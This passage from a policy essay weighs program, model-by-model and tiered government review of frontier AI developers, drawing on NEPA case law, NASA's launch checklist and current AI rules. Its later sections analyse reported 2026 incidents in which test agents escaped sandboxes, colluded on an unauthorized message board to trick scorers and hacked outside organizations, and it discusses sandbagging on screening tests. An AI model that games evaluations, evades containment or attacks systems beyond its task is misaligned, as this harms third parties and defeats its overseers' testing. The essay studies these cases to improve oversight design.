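A company might try to escape a spending trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this. Courts can "pierce the veil" and look past a company's separate legal identity to its owners. Bankruptcy courts can combine the assets and debts of related companies, labor law can treat linked firms as one employer, and bank regulators consider whether firms are under common control. With so few companies at the frontier, such a scheme would also be easy to spot. The reply is convincing, and a drafter could strengthen it by counting the spending of all companies under common control toward the trigger.

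Firms behind the frontier pose a much harder problem. If dangerous abilities spread until models well short of the best can help many people make biological weapons, a $1 billion trigger would miss the smaller developers of those models. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the leading firms would still create distinctive risks, such as models that scheme against their developers during training, and would still need regulation of their own. This shows that company regulation would remain necessary, but not that it would be enough. They concede that "we do not have any very good answer" for models behind the frontier.

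The options they list are all incomplete. A second set of company rules might work as long as the dangerous models came from a manageable number of firms, but they doubt this would last. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between governments. They favor heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, but that defense would probably use frontier models, so the question of how to regulate the leading firms would remain.

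How much this gap matters depends on how long dangerous abilities stay expensive to develop. While they cost billions of dollars, a spending trigger misses little. If a firm could develop them for $50 million, both a spending trigger and a high compute threshold would probably miss it.

### The breeder reactor case

A similar choice arose in American environmental law in the early 1970s, over a new kind of nuclear reactor called a breeder, which makes more fuel than it uses. Fast neutrons from its core turn uranium-238, the common form of uranium, into plutonium-239, which, unlike uranium-238, can sustain a chain reaction. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency then in charge of nuclear research, wanted a commercial industry of breeders cooled by liquid sodium, and published a ten-volume plan for one in 1968. In June 1971 President Nixon committed the country to demonstrating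 a breeder successfully by 1980. The AEC expected the government to spend more than $2 billion.

The Scientists' Institute for Public Information sued for an impact statement on the whole program. The AEC accepted that NEPA required a statement for each major test facility and demonstration plant, and had already written two. It denied that the program needed its own statement, but its arguments conflicted. In its brief, the AEC promised that each plant's statement would also assess the program, but it also quoted its chairman, who thought it would be a big mistake to address such broad questions in a report about one plant. The AEC offered an "environmental survey" of the program but didn't make clear whether the survey would follow NEPA's procedures. It also argued that a program statement would be premature because writing one would mean guessing about the future.

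The district court agreed with the AEC that the program was still at the research stage and needed no statement yet. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), in an opinion by Judge J. Skelly Wright. The court found that NEPA applied to the program for two reasons. First, the AEC's yearly requests to Congress for money amounted to proposals for legislation. Second, the program was a major federal action, because utilities could not build breeders until someone had developed the technology. Developing it therefore affected the environment as much as a construction permit did.

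Wright's practical concern was that once a technology is commercially ready, the research money invested in it "acts to compel" its application. The AEC admitted that its spending on this breeder had slowed the development of other technologies. If the agency reviewed environmental effects only plant by plant, it might rule out the alternatives before anyone had compared them.

Some effects also become clear only when they are added up across the whole program. The AEC expected the country to have about 600,000 cubic feet of highly radioactive waste by 2000, which would be hazardous for hundreds of years. Wright thought the agency could estimate the program's total waste, and the land needed to store it, from figures it already had. He gave little weight to the argument that future effects were too speculative to forecast, because the AEC had already prepared a cost-benefit analysis with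 projections beyond 2000, although it had not quantified environmental costs.

The court found timing the hardest question. An agency that writes a program statement too early can offer only guesses, and one that writes it too late has already spent the money. Wright listed four factors to weigh:

- how likely the technology is to become commercially feasible, and how soon;
- how much meaningful information exists about its effects and about the alternatives;
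- how far the program is making commitments that nobody can reverse and closing off options;
- how severe the environmental effects will be if the technology succeeds.

All four supported writing the breeder statement immediately. For long research programs in general, the court suggested that agencies check regularly, perhaps once a year, whether it was time to write a statement, and give reasons if they decided to wait.

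The court allowed the AEC to put the program analysis inside a plant's impact statement, though Wright thought a separate statement made more sense because the issues and the readers were different. *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973) already called this a "tiered" approach.

The comparison with AI is strongest on the pressure that investment creates. A developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model has strong reasons to use it, and a review of the finished model begins after the developer has spent most of the money. The comparison is weaker on cumulative effects. An agency can estimate the waste from hundreds of reactors by adding up the waste from each, but a reviewer has to inspect a company's security and governance directly because all its models share them.

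### What became of the breeder program

The AEC prepared the program statement and issued a proposed final version in January 1975. Congress had already voted to split the agency, and the breeder program passed to the new Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). The AEC had originally planned for 400 commercial breeders by 2000, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *A Look at the Present Status of the Breeder Reactor Program* (1975), and its 1969 study had projected about 500. In 1975, ERDA estimated between zero and 80. The expected cost of commercializing breeders had risen from $3.9 billion in 1969 to $10.7 billion in 1974.

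The program statement made the AEC's assumptions public, and other agencies criticized them. The Environmental Protection Agency disputed the claim that the chance of a major accident was one in ten million a year. The EPA, the General Accounting Office and the Rand Corporation all concluded that the AEC had overstated the breeder's benefits. ERDA's own review board acknowledged a significant omission on reactor safety. ERDA nevertheless kept the breeder as its highest research priority. Its head, Robert Seamans, left critics with the burden of proof when he said that stopping the program would be justified only if someone demonstrated that the breeder could not be safe, environmentally sound and competitive.

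The program continued for another eight years. *Fast Reactor Development in the United States* (Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, 2009) attributes its end mainly to poor economics and to fears of nuclear proliferation, which grew after India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974. President Carter tried to cancel the planned demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee, in 1977, but Congress kept funding it. GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979) described the result as a stalemate. Congress ended the funding in October 1983, when the estimated cost had passed $4 billion. Thomas Cochran was not a neutral historian, because he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had represented the Scientists' Institute in court. But nothing in his account suggests that the program statement ended the program.

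The statement's forecasts were also very wrong. Cochran and colleagues show that it projected about 2,000 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity for 2008, when the actual figure was about 100. The AEC wanted the breeder to succeed and wrote the review itself. An AI developer reviewing its own program would have a similar motive for optimism, which is a good reason to have an outside examiner do the review.

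### When a program exists

Three years after the breeder ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court took a stricter view of when a program exists. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups wanted one impact statement for coal development across the Northern Great Plains, which covers parts of Wyoming, Montana, North Dakota and South Dakota. The Department of the Interior had written a statement for its national coal-leasing program, and federal agencies had written others for local projects. They had not written one for the region because the government had no regional plan.

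The appeals court had concluded that officials were "contemplating" a regional plan, because the department had begun three studies of power, water and the environment in the area. Environmental Law Reporter's *NEPA Off the Top* identifies Wright as the author of that opinion too. The opinion's test used essentially the same four factors as the breeder case. The Supreme Court reversed, finding that the studies only gathered background information and contained no proposal. Without a regional plan, nobody could predict how much coal development there would be, so an impact statement would have nothing definite to analyze.

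The Court also rejected the four-part test. Under NEPA as it then stood, an agency needed a final statement when it made a recommendation or report on a proposal for federal action, and the statute "mentions nothing about a balancing of factors". The factors may still help someone drafting an AI law decide when a program review should begin, but courts cannot be expected to apply them under NEPA.

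A frontier AI developer looks more like the breeder program than the coal region because it has one budget, one management and shared security rules. But it may never make a single proposal covering all its work, so a law that required one before review could begin might never apply. A spending trigger avoids this problem because review begins when the developer's spending reaches a level set in the law. The law would still have to define which of the developer's activities the review covers.

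### Present schemes aimed at the developer

The White House accord of September 2026 is aimed at developers, but it is voluntary. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which provides for annual audits. An audit can establish whether a company followed its own safety framework, but deciding whether that framework was strict enough requires a separate standard.

Setting that standard is the main purpose of ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August 2026. Every covered developer would have to publish a framework that met federal minimum standards in five areas:

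- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- offensive cyber capability;
- automated AI research and development;
- harmful manipulation;
- autonomy, including loss of control.

ARI uses the mixed kind of trigger, which covers a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. This would exclude a company that spends $2 billion on frontier research but has never started a training run of that size, although Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, which relies on spending alone, would cover it. ARI's trigger would also cover a company that spends $150 million on a single run of that size, which their wording would exclude. ARI wants the regulator to review the compute figure on a fixed schedule and eventually to define frontier models by their capabilities.

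Government examiners would check continuously whether each developer followed its framework and whether the framework met the federal standards. They would include a standing team for each company's safety practices, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Accredited private firms could later take over much of the compliance work, but ARI would never let them decide whether a framework was adequate.

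The blueprint also keeps model testing. A test can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold and that the company did nothing about it, while an inspection can show that the company never ran the test. ARI counts internal use as deployment, so a developer could not avoid these duties by using a model only internally.

Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their AI research. The reports would include the share of compute devoted to autonomous work and the share of the output that a human had examined. If the automation changed materially between reports, the developer would have to tell the government within four business days of discovering the change, so the notice could arrive after the change had taken effect. This resembles the disclosure design in Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper but covers a narrower subject. ARI would not let the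 government penalize a developer solely for a truthful disclosure, which should make developers less tempted to avoid looking for bad news.

In an emergency, senior officials could order a developer to stop developing, using or releasing a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

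## The case for one program review followed by lighter model reviews

Supporters of tiered review accept an argument from each side. They agree that an examiner can study a company's shared security and internal rules once, and that only testing a particular model can establish what it can do.

OpenAI's and ARI's blueprints already pair a review of the company with tests of its models. Tiering adds a reliance test that formally connects the two, and most of the difficulty is in designing that test. If it is too strict, almost every model gets a full review and the program review saves little, but if it is too loose, a dangerous model can pass because its predecessors were safe.

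### NASA's checklist for routine spacecraft

NASA has used a reliance test for its scientific spacecraft since 2002. Before that, it wrote environmental documents for individual missions and some programs, and these repeated one another. The rocket caused most of the environmental effects and the spacecraft added little, and NASA had already studied the rockets and launch sites.

NASA (2011) describes the method in its updated *Final Environmental Assessment for Launch of NASA Routine Payloads on Expendable Launch Vehicles*. For the 2002 version, staff examined 20 recent and proposed NASA and Air Force payloads and excluded those with unusual hazards. They took the highest value they found for each remaining hazard, such as the amount of propellant, and added 25 percent for future growth. These values defined an imaginary "envelope spacecraft" that carried the maximum of every hazard. NASA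 concluded that launching even this spacecraft would do no substantial harm, so it could classify any real spacecraft within those limits as routine.

Staff apply the limits early in a mission's design by answering 15 yes-or-no questions. These include whether the mission would bring back a sample from another world, use a combination of rocket and launch site that is not on the approved list, or push the year's launches above the number already reviewed. Staff also check whether it would exceed any of the limits, such as 3,200 kilograms of liquid propellant and 10 kilowatts of radar power. If every answer is no, NASA files a short Record of Environmental Consideration that cites the assessment. Any yes requires further analysis or clarification.

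Some hazards add up, and NASA has a rule for radioactive material that takes this into account. Staff divide the activity of each isotope on board by a reference value that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes for that isotope, then add the results:

mission multiple = a₁/A₁ + a₂/A₂ + a₃/A₃ + …

Here each a is the activity on board and each A is the reference value. A total of 10 or more rules out routine treatment. A spacecraft with three sources that score 4, 4 and 3 would total 11 and fail, although each source would pass alone. Similarly, two payloads on one rocket count as routine only if together they stay within the limits. An AI scheme needs a similar rule for models that work together, such as Ball and Ramakrishnan's hypothetical pair, in which one model has the skill and the other has the secret data.

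The last question on NASA's checklist covers anything with potentially substantial effects that the limits do not address, such as a new material. It protects against unforeseen hazards, but only if someone notices them.

The 2002 assessment covered 27 missions, all of them successful. This is weak evidence that the checklist works, because those launches would probably have done little environmental damage under any procedure. The history of the limits is more instructive. Spacecraft soon became larger and more complex, and in 2011 NASA raised several limits it considered unnecessarily low, giving technical reasons. For example, it argued that a spacecraft carrying less liquid propellant than a Delta II rocket could not do more harm than the rocket, which earlier reviews had cleared. An AI regulator would come under the same pressure to raise its limits, and should have to show that a higher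 limit is safe, not just that new models exceed the old one.

NASA's regulations, as of September 2026, still allow tiering for projects within the scope of a programmatic analysis.

### Building the scheme for AI

The program review would start with the practices that apply to all of the developer's models. An outside examiner would inspect how the company protects its weights, vets its staff, monitors internal use of its models and decides whether to release them. The examiner would also check whether the company follows its safety framework. Internal records might show, for example, whether anyone has ever delayed a release because of a bad test result.

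The company's testing methods need the closest attention because every later review will depend on them. If its test for biological weapons leaves out an important step in making one, the test won't show whether any later model can help with that step. The examiner could have a different team repeat some of the company's old tests. It could also look for abilities that the company missed and users discovered after a release.

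The regulator would then set the limits, meaning the range of capabilities, uses and safeguards for which the program findings hold. NASA could add 25 percent to its highest values because its staff could calculate what that much propellant would do. Nobody can test an AI model that does not exist yet, so it is better to start by asking how capable a model could become before the existing safeguards stopped being adequate.

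Suppose the company's best model solves 40 percent of the tasks in a cyberattack test. To simulate a stronger model, the examiner lets human experts help this one, and finds that the company's monitoring still catches the attacks. The regulator might then set the limit at 50 percent. Like NASA's limit, this is 25 percent above the highest value, but the margin is harder to interpret. A quarter more propellant makes a somewhat larger fire, while a model that scores ten points higher might be the first to carry out a complete attack.

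The review should end in a written decision. For a programmatic review under NEPA, the Council on Environmental Quality wanted the decision to describe the alternatives considered, the safeguards adopted and a program to monitor and enforce them. A decision on an AI developer would also list each finding that later model reviews may rely on, with the evidence and its date, and the questions left for those reviews. It would need an expiry date too. The regulator could publish the limits and its reasoning and keep the company's security details in a confidential annex.

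Before using each later model internally, the developer would file a short form signed by a senior executive. The form would compare the model with every limit, include the test results and list what had changed since the program review. The regulator would have a fixed number of days to accept the form, ask for more evidence or order a full review. NASA fills in the checklist for its own missions, but a private developer would have a large financial stake in the answers, so the regulator should repeat some of the tests itself.

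### Working through the reliance test

Under NEPA, the Council on Environmental Quality set two conditions for the lighter review of a project with no new significant effects. The parts of the project that cause significant effects must not have changed since the program review, and the agency must explain why the earlier analysis and safeguards were adequate.

For AI, this means even a dangerous model can qualify for a short review. If the program review covered a model that could help with cyberattacks and found its safeguards adequate, reviewers have nothing new to assess in a second model with the same ability and safeguards, but they would need to assess an unfamiliar ability even in a weaker model.

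The table below applies an AI checklist to two invented models, Alder and Birch, from the same invented developer. All the figures are illustrative.

| Item | Limit in the program review | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability results | At most 50% on a cyberattack test and 30% on a biology test | 42% and 21% | 44% and 24% |
| Autonomy: length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time | At most 40 hours | 30 hours | 90 hours |
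| Tool access | Web search, and running code on an isolated computer | Same | Also controls users' computers and can start copies of itself |
| Safeguards | The misuse filters and customer checks that the examiner tested | Same | Same |
| Training method | Methods that the examiner studied | Same, with extra training for speed | New method that makes the model's written reasoning hard to follow |
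| Release form | Customers use the model on the developer's servers | Same | Same |
| Result | | Short review | Full review |

Alder is a faster version of an existing model and passes all six items. Its test scores are estimates, so the regulator adds four points to each for measurement error. The results, 46 and 25 percent, are still below the limits. The short review would then confirm that the filters and customer checks work on Alder, since a safeguard that works on one model may fail on another.

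Birch also passes the two capability tests, even with the four points added, so a regulator who looked only at scores would let it through. It fails on autonomy, tool access and training method. The program review found that staff could monitor models by reading their reasoning, but this finding does not hold for Birch. The safeguards have not changed, but the examiner never tested them against a model that can work alone for the equivalent of two weeks and copy itself.

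A full review of Birch would test it with all its tools, attack its safeguards under the new conditions and end in a decision about internal use and release. Reviewers could still accept the program review's findings on matters Birch does not affect, such as the locks on the data center. If the developer planned to use the new training method for all its later models, the program review would need a supplement, because otherwise each of Birch's successors would fail on the same item.

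Some models should get a full review whatever their scores. A missing test result should count as a failure. A serious incident involving a similar model should suspend reliance on the program review until someone understands the cause. Publishing a model's weights should always require a full review because it is irreversible. The regulator would also need the power to call in a model for a reason not on the checklist, as NASA's last question allows.

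Each new model should always be compared with the fixed limits, because comparing it with the previous model allows the standard to drift. If each release may be 5 percent more capable than the last, the tenth release can be 63 percent more capable than the model the examiner studied (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

### Two tiers in existing rules

Several sets of AI rules already combine a document about the company with a document about each model. The European Union has the most developed version. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties for models that pose systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

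A developer that signs must write a Safety and Security Framework for its models. The Framework defines levels of risk, the safeguards required at each level and who in the company is responsible. It also includes an estimate of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. A tiered scheme could use this estimate to predict when the limits of a program review will stop being useful. The developer must assess the Framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests it is inadequate. The assessment covers whether the developer has followed the Framework and whether the Framework suits the models the developer expects to build over the next year.

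Before putting a model on the market, the developer does a full risk assessment and writes a Model Report. It normally gives the report to the EU's AI Office by the day of release, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. The developer updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the case for the model's safety, it must do a new full assessment before selling the changed version.

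The code also contains something close to a reliance test. A developer can compare a new model with an earlier "safe reference model" and treat the new one as "similarly safe or safer" if three conditions hold:

- the developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk;
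- no known difference in design, abilities, tools or safeguards would materially raise the risk, and there is no other reason to believe it has risen.

The developer must allow a safety margin wide enough to cover uncertainty in these judgments. It makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks. This is more precise than a single pass or fail, and a statute could copy it by requiring full tests only for the risks on which a model exceeds the limits.

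A model that qualifies on a risk does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies on every risk, the developer can also skip the six-month updates. If the reference model later loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

The weakest part is the definition of a reference model. A model must normally complete the full assessment before serving as one, but Samwald and colleagues make an exception for models that were on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. These models qualify if the developer knows enough about them and has no reasonable grounds to consider their risks unacceptable. American courts would not let an agency tier to a document that had never been reviewed. The exception will matter less as developers retire their older models.

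After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor asked for expert advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which developers would publish more about their models and outsiders would check their claims. SB 53, which the governor signed that September, focuses more on publication than on checking. A developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

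New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. When Bommasani and colleagues wrote in June 2025, New York and Illinois were considering bills that would have combined published safety protocols with annual third-party audits. New York's final text dropped the audits and closely follows SB 53, with a framework for the company and a report for each new model. It adds an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

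Anthropic has its own two-tier system. Since February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy has provided for Risk Reports every three to six months. These reports assess the risk from its models together and explain how the safeguards reduce it. The company also publishes a system card for each major release. Outside experts review the Risk Reports only in certain circumstances, and the company can change the policy whenever it likes, which it could not do with a legal duty.

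| Scheme | Company-wide document | How often it is refreshed | Model document | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Safety and Security Framework | At least every 12 months | Model Report by release; updates every six months for the most capable models | The developer, outside evaluators for some models, and the AI Office |
| SB 53 | Published framework | At least yearly | Report at release | The developer; the attorney general can seek penalties |
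| RAISE Act | Published framework | At least yearly | Report at release | The developer; a state office oversees compliance |
| Anthropic's policy | Risk Report | Every three to six months | System card at release | Anthropic, with outside reviewers in some cases |

These schemes show that developers can work with two sets of documents. They are weaker evidence for tiered government review, because none of them has an official examine the company first and then decide what later models may rely on. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) notes in its comparison of safety policies that developers make their own go/no-go decisions under the EU code. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models since August 2, 2026, but the code does not require the Commission's approval before a release.

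Most of them also lack public comment. NASA (2011) announced a draft of even its routine-payload assessment that August, and the final version included a table of responses to comments. Under the EU code, the public may see only a summary of a Framework or Model Report. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers publish these summaries when necessary to reduce risks, and don't have to for models that count as similarly safe or safer.

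The schemes also do not require a developer to compare alternatives. The EU code requires the developer to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable after safeguards. An analysis modeled on NEPA would also cover whether releasing the model only to a few hundred vetted customers would bring most of the benefit with much less risk.

A statute could require public comment and consideration of alternatives in the program review, where the public would have months to respond and the choices would affect many models. Public comment on every short form would add weeks to a review that is supposed to be quick, and outsiders would have little to comment on if the model were routine. An official needs to make the decision at both tiers, because otherwise the developer would decide for itself whether its model had passed the reliance test.

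### Knowing that a model is inside the limits

The hardest premise to defend is that a regulator can know a model is within the limits before anyone has fully tested it. NASA can read the mass of propellant from a spacecraft's design and complete the checklist before anyone builds it. An AI developer likewise knows four of the six items on the AI checklist in advance, namely its training method, tools, safeguards and release plans. The other two, capability and autonomy, depend on what the trained model can do. If only a full set of tests can settle them, the reviewer has to do most of the full review to find out whether the model needs one.

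Supporters can reply that a quick screening test for every model would be enough. The developer would run a mostly automated set of tests at fixed points during training and again before internal use. A model that scored well below the limits would go on to the short review, and one that came close to or exceeded them would get the full tests. The code by Samwald and colleagues requires something similar. Its signatories run "lighter-touch" tests at trigger points that they define by time, training compute or stage of development, and must look more closely if the results are worrying. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for the full tests for most risks, so a screening test that took two or three days would save a lot of time.

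A screening test will miss some models that exceed the limits and flag some that don't. Suppose 5 of every 100 models exceed the limits, and the screening catches 4 of them but wrongly flags 10 of the other 95. The regulator would do 14 full reviews instead of 100, and one model that needed a full review would not get one. Whether this is acceptable depends on what that model can do. In the worst case, the harm from missing it could far outweigh the savings on all the others.

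These rates are invented, and measuring the real ones would be slow. The regulator could randomly choose some of the models that pass the screening and give them the full tests anyway, but there are few frontier models, so the sample would be small. Suppose the first ten checks find nothing wrong. If a share p of the models that pass exceed the limits, the chance of ten clean results is (1 − p)¹⁰. That chance stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 26 percent, so ten clean results would not rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that one in four passing models exceeds the limits.

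A short test can also underestimate a model, because it takes skilled people to find the instructions, tools and thinking time that bring out its best performance. The EU code requires the full tests to match the efforts of people who might misuse the model, but exempts the lighter-touch tests from this standard. The benchmarks for "similarly safe or safer" models do have to meet it. A screening test that decides whether a model can skip the full review should follow the stricter rule.

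Some models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Samwald and colleagues list the ability to detect an evaluation as a possible source of risk and require developers to minimize the chance of "sandbagging", or deliberately performing below ability. A short automated test is probably easier to recognize than a long, varied one. A sandbagging model would score low and go straight to the lighter review, so the screening would miss the kind of model that most needs attention.

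A test can also be too easy to show how much a new model has improved. If the reference model already solves 98 percent of the problems, a far more capable successor can gain at most two percentage points. The regulator would need to replace such tests before models reach the top of the scale, and retest the reference model on the new problems so that the scores are comparable. Even then, the screening covers only the dangers that someone has written a test for.

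Screening is most convincing when there are independent reasons to expect a model to stay inside the limits. A cheaper version of a reviewed model, or one that adds a language, is unlikely to gain a dangerous ability, so a low score is what the developer already had reason to expect. The same low score from a model trained with ten times the compute would be surprising, and poor testing would be a likely explanation. New generations should therefore get a full review whatever their screening results, and the short route should be for variants of models that have already had a full review.

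A model's size is not enough to decide which group it belongs to. A regulator that treated every small model as a variant would have given OpenAI's o1-mini the short review, despite its strength in coding and mathematics. Under the question about training method, o1-mini would have received a full review because OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering.

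## What each approach catches and misses

The three approaches can be tested against several incidents from 2026. No government had any of these mandates at the time. The companies and outside investigators have reported what happened, but what a reviewer would have noticed is a matter of judgment, and hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were.

This section compares three hypothetical reviewers. A release reviewer receives each model, with its safeguards and test results, about a month before public launch. A program reviewer inspects the whole company once a year and receives reports of serious incidents in between. A tiered reviewer does the same inspection and also receives a form and test results for each later model before the company uses it internally.

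### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's agents (models that use tools and work through long tasks on their own) escaped it and, between July 11 and 13, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that only a few employees used and the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

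METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat on the exercises, and about 700 joined the attack. Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. The most common reason the agents wrote down was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The investigators took no payment, but they relied on data from OpenAI, nearly all of it from July 7 to 13. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response from the investigation.

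The evidence on earlier warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself:

| Date | What OpenAI reports | Days before the break-in began |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | 46 |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop | 14 |
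| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down | 6 |
| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resumed | 4 |

On July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI linked it to its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

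A release reviewer would have seen almost none of this. OpenAI would have submitted Sol with the safeguards that customers get, and not the research model. OpenAI later estimated that its normal ChatGPT setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during these exercises. If that is even roughly right, a test of the commercial product would have looked reassuring. A duty to assess models before internal use, as in Amodei's outline, would have covered the research model, but the assessment might still have come too late, because the trouble began in May, during training.

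An annual program inspection would have had a better chance of catching warning signs, though not of finding the software flaws that let the agents out, since nobody knew about some of them. The examiner might have noticed that many test runs shared one set of login details, or asked who had the authority to stop a test and on what grounds. Old test scores showed that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, so an examiner could also have asked what a very persistent model does when it cannot solve its task. OpenAI later found that these 198 accounted for 93 percent of the exercises the agents discussed on the message board.

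Between inspections, the program reviewer would have depended on what OpenAI chose to report. Staff did not consider the June 27 alert serious enough to stop the test, so they would probably not have reported it as a serious incident. If the rule had let OpenAI judge which incidents were serious, the first notice might have arrived on July 5, or not until after the break-in. A rule with a factual trigger, such as any test model reaching the internet without permission, would have required a notice in late May. ARI's standing examiners could have read the logs themselves, but they would have had to recognize a strange kind of event that OpenAI's staff had underestimated.

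The tiered reviewer would have had the same chances, plus a form describing the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. That training might have been enough to fail the reliance test and lead to a full review. But a full review would include dangerous-capability tests, and in this case the test itself caused the harm. The program review therefore has to establish that the test environment is secure before anyone tests a dangerous model in it.

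Testing Sol alone would also have missed how the agents pooled their work. Some Sol agents used material that other agents had posted on the message board, so a model that customers could buy was using discoveries made by a model that no outsider had seen.

A tiered scheme that suspends reliance after an incident with a "similar" model needs a rule for which models count as similar. On July 19, agents running another internal model regained control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. That model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior. OpenAI said, according to Fortune (2026), that Astra itself was not part of the Hugging Face incident. It would still be safer to count Astra as similar, at least until OpenAI explains why the different post-training should matter.

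A release reviewer would also have had no say over what OpenAI trained next, because a release mandate covers only the models that eventually come out of training. On August 28, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had paused after introducing new safety and security requirements, while holding back some smaller experimental runs. A program mandate could cover the decision to restart that run and hold back the others.

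### One fault across three Anthropic models

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched its own records for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet during tests that should have been sealed off. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The six runs made up three incidents, each involving a different model: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

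All three incidents happened because Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access when the machines were actually online. The error came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helps run such tests. The earliest incidents date from April. On July 23, Anthropic started its review and stopped its cyber evaluations, and by the next day it had identified all three incidents. The two affected organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

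A program reviewer could have found this fault in April or earlier by trying to open a website from one of the test machines. Anthropic lists a check of internet access among the measures that could have exposed the fault sooner. But the inspection would have needed to include Irregular, because a reviewer who looked only at Anthropic's own systems could have missed it.

A release reviewer would have had to find it in the transcripts. Suppose the reviewer had read 1,000 of the 141,006 at random. The chance of including at least one of the six harmful runs would have been

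1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.04

or about 4 percent. For an even chance, the reviewer would have had to read about 15,400. A targeted search works much better than reading at random, as Anthropic showed when it found all three incidents in two days, but the reviewer has to know what to search for. Before July, few people were looking for this.

The tiered reviewer would probably have caught the fault during the program inspection and gained little from the model forms. If the inspection had missed it, the forms for all three models might have been based on tests run in the same faulty environment.

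But the models did not behave alike. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that the target was real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. The internal model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. A program reviewer concentrating on the faulty connection could have overlooked these differences, which matter a great deal when deciding which model to release. Anthropic warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison, and sees them as closer to an operational failure than a training failure. That reading also favors Anthropic, since it sells the models, although the company did criticize the lengths to which Mythos 5 went.

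Government testers have had similar trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions outside its simulated networks, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI had given the agents live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. OpenAI attributes two of the actions to GPT-5.6 Sol and says nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. AISI described the behavior as "possible, sustained, and new", and on October 1 it published an update on the security changes it had made since.

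None of the three approaches covers the security of the examiners, because all of them review only the developer or its models. This gap is most serious for model-by-model review, which would require the most government testing. A law that required dangerous-capability tests would need to hold public testers and private contractors to the same security standards as developers.

### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

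The strongest evidence for testing each model comes from AISI's comparison of three OpenAI models, described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI gave each model a cybersecurity exercise and recorded whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. Other language models simulated the entire scenario, so the tested model could not affect real systems. AISI also turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, the automatic filters that should block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

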